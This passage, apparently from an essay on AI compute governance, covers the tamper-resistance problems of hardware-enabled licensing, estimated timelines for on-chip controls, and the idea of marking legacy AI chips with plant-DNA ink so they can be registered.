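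Licensing would also need much stronger protection against tampering than an ordinary commercial product does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the main unsolved problems. According to an estimate quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

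None of these locks could be added to the roughly 20 million AI chips already in use, because a finished chip has no room for new circuits. For older parts, Guin and colleagues suggest marking the package instead, for example with ink containing a unique sequence of plant DNA. Such a mark could identify an old chip that its owner had declared, but an owner who wanted to keep a chip off the registry wouldn't bring it in for marking.
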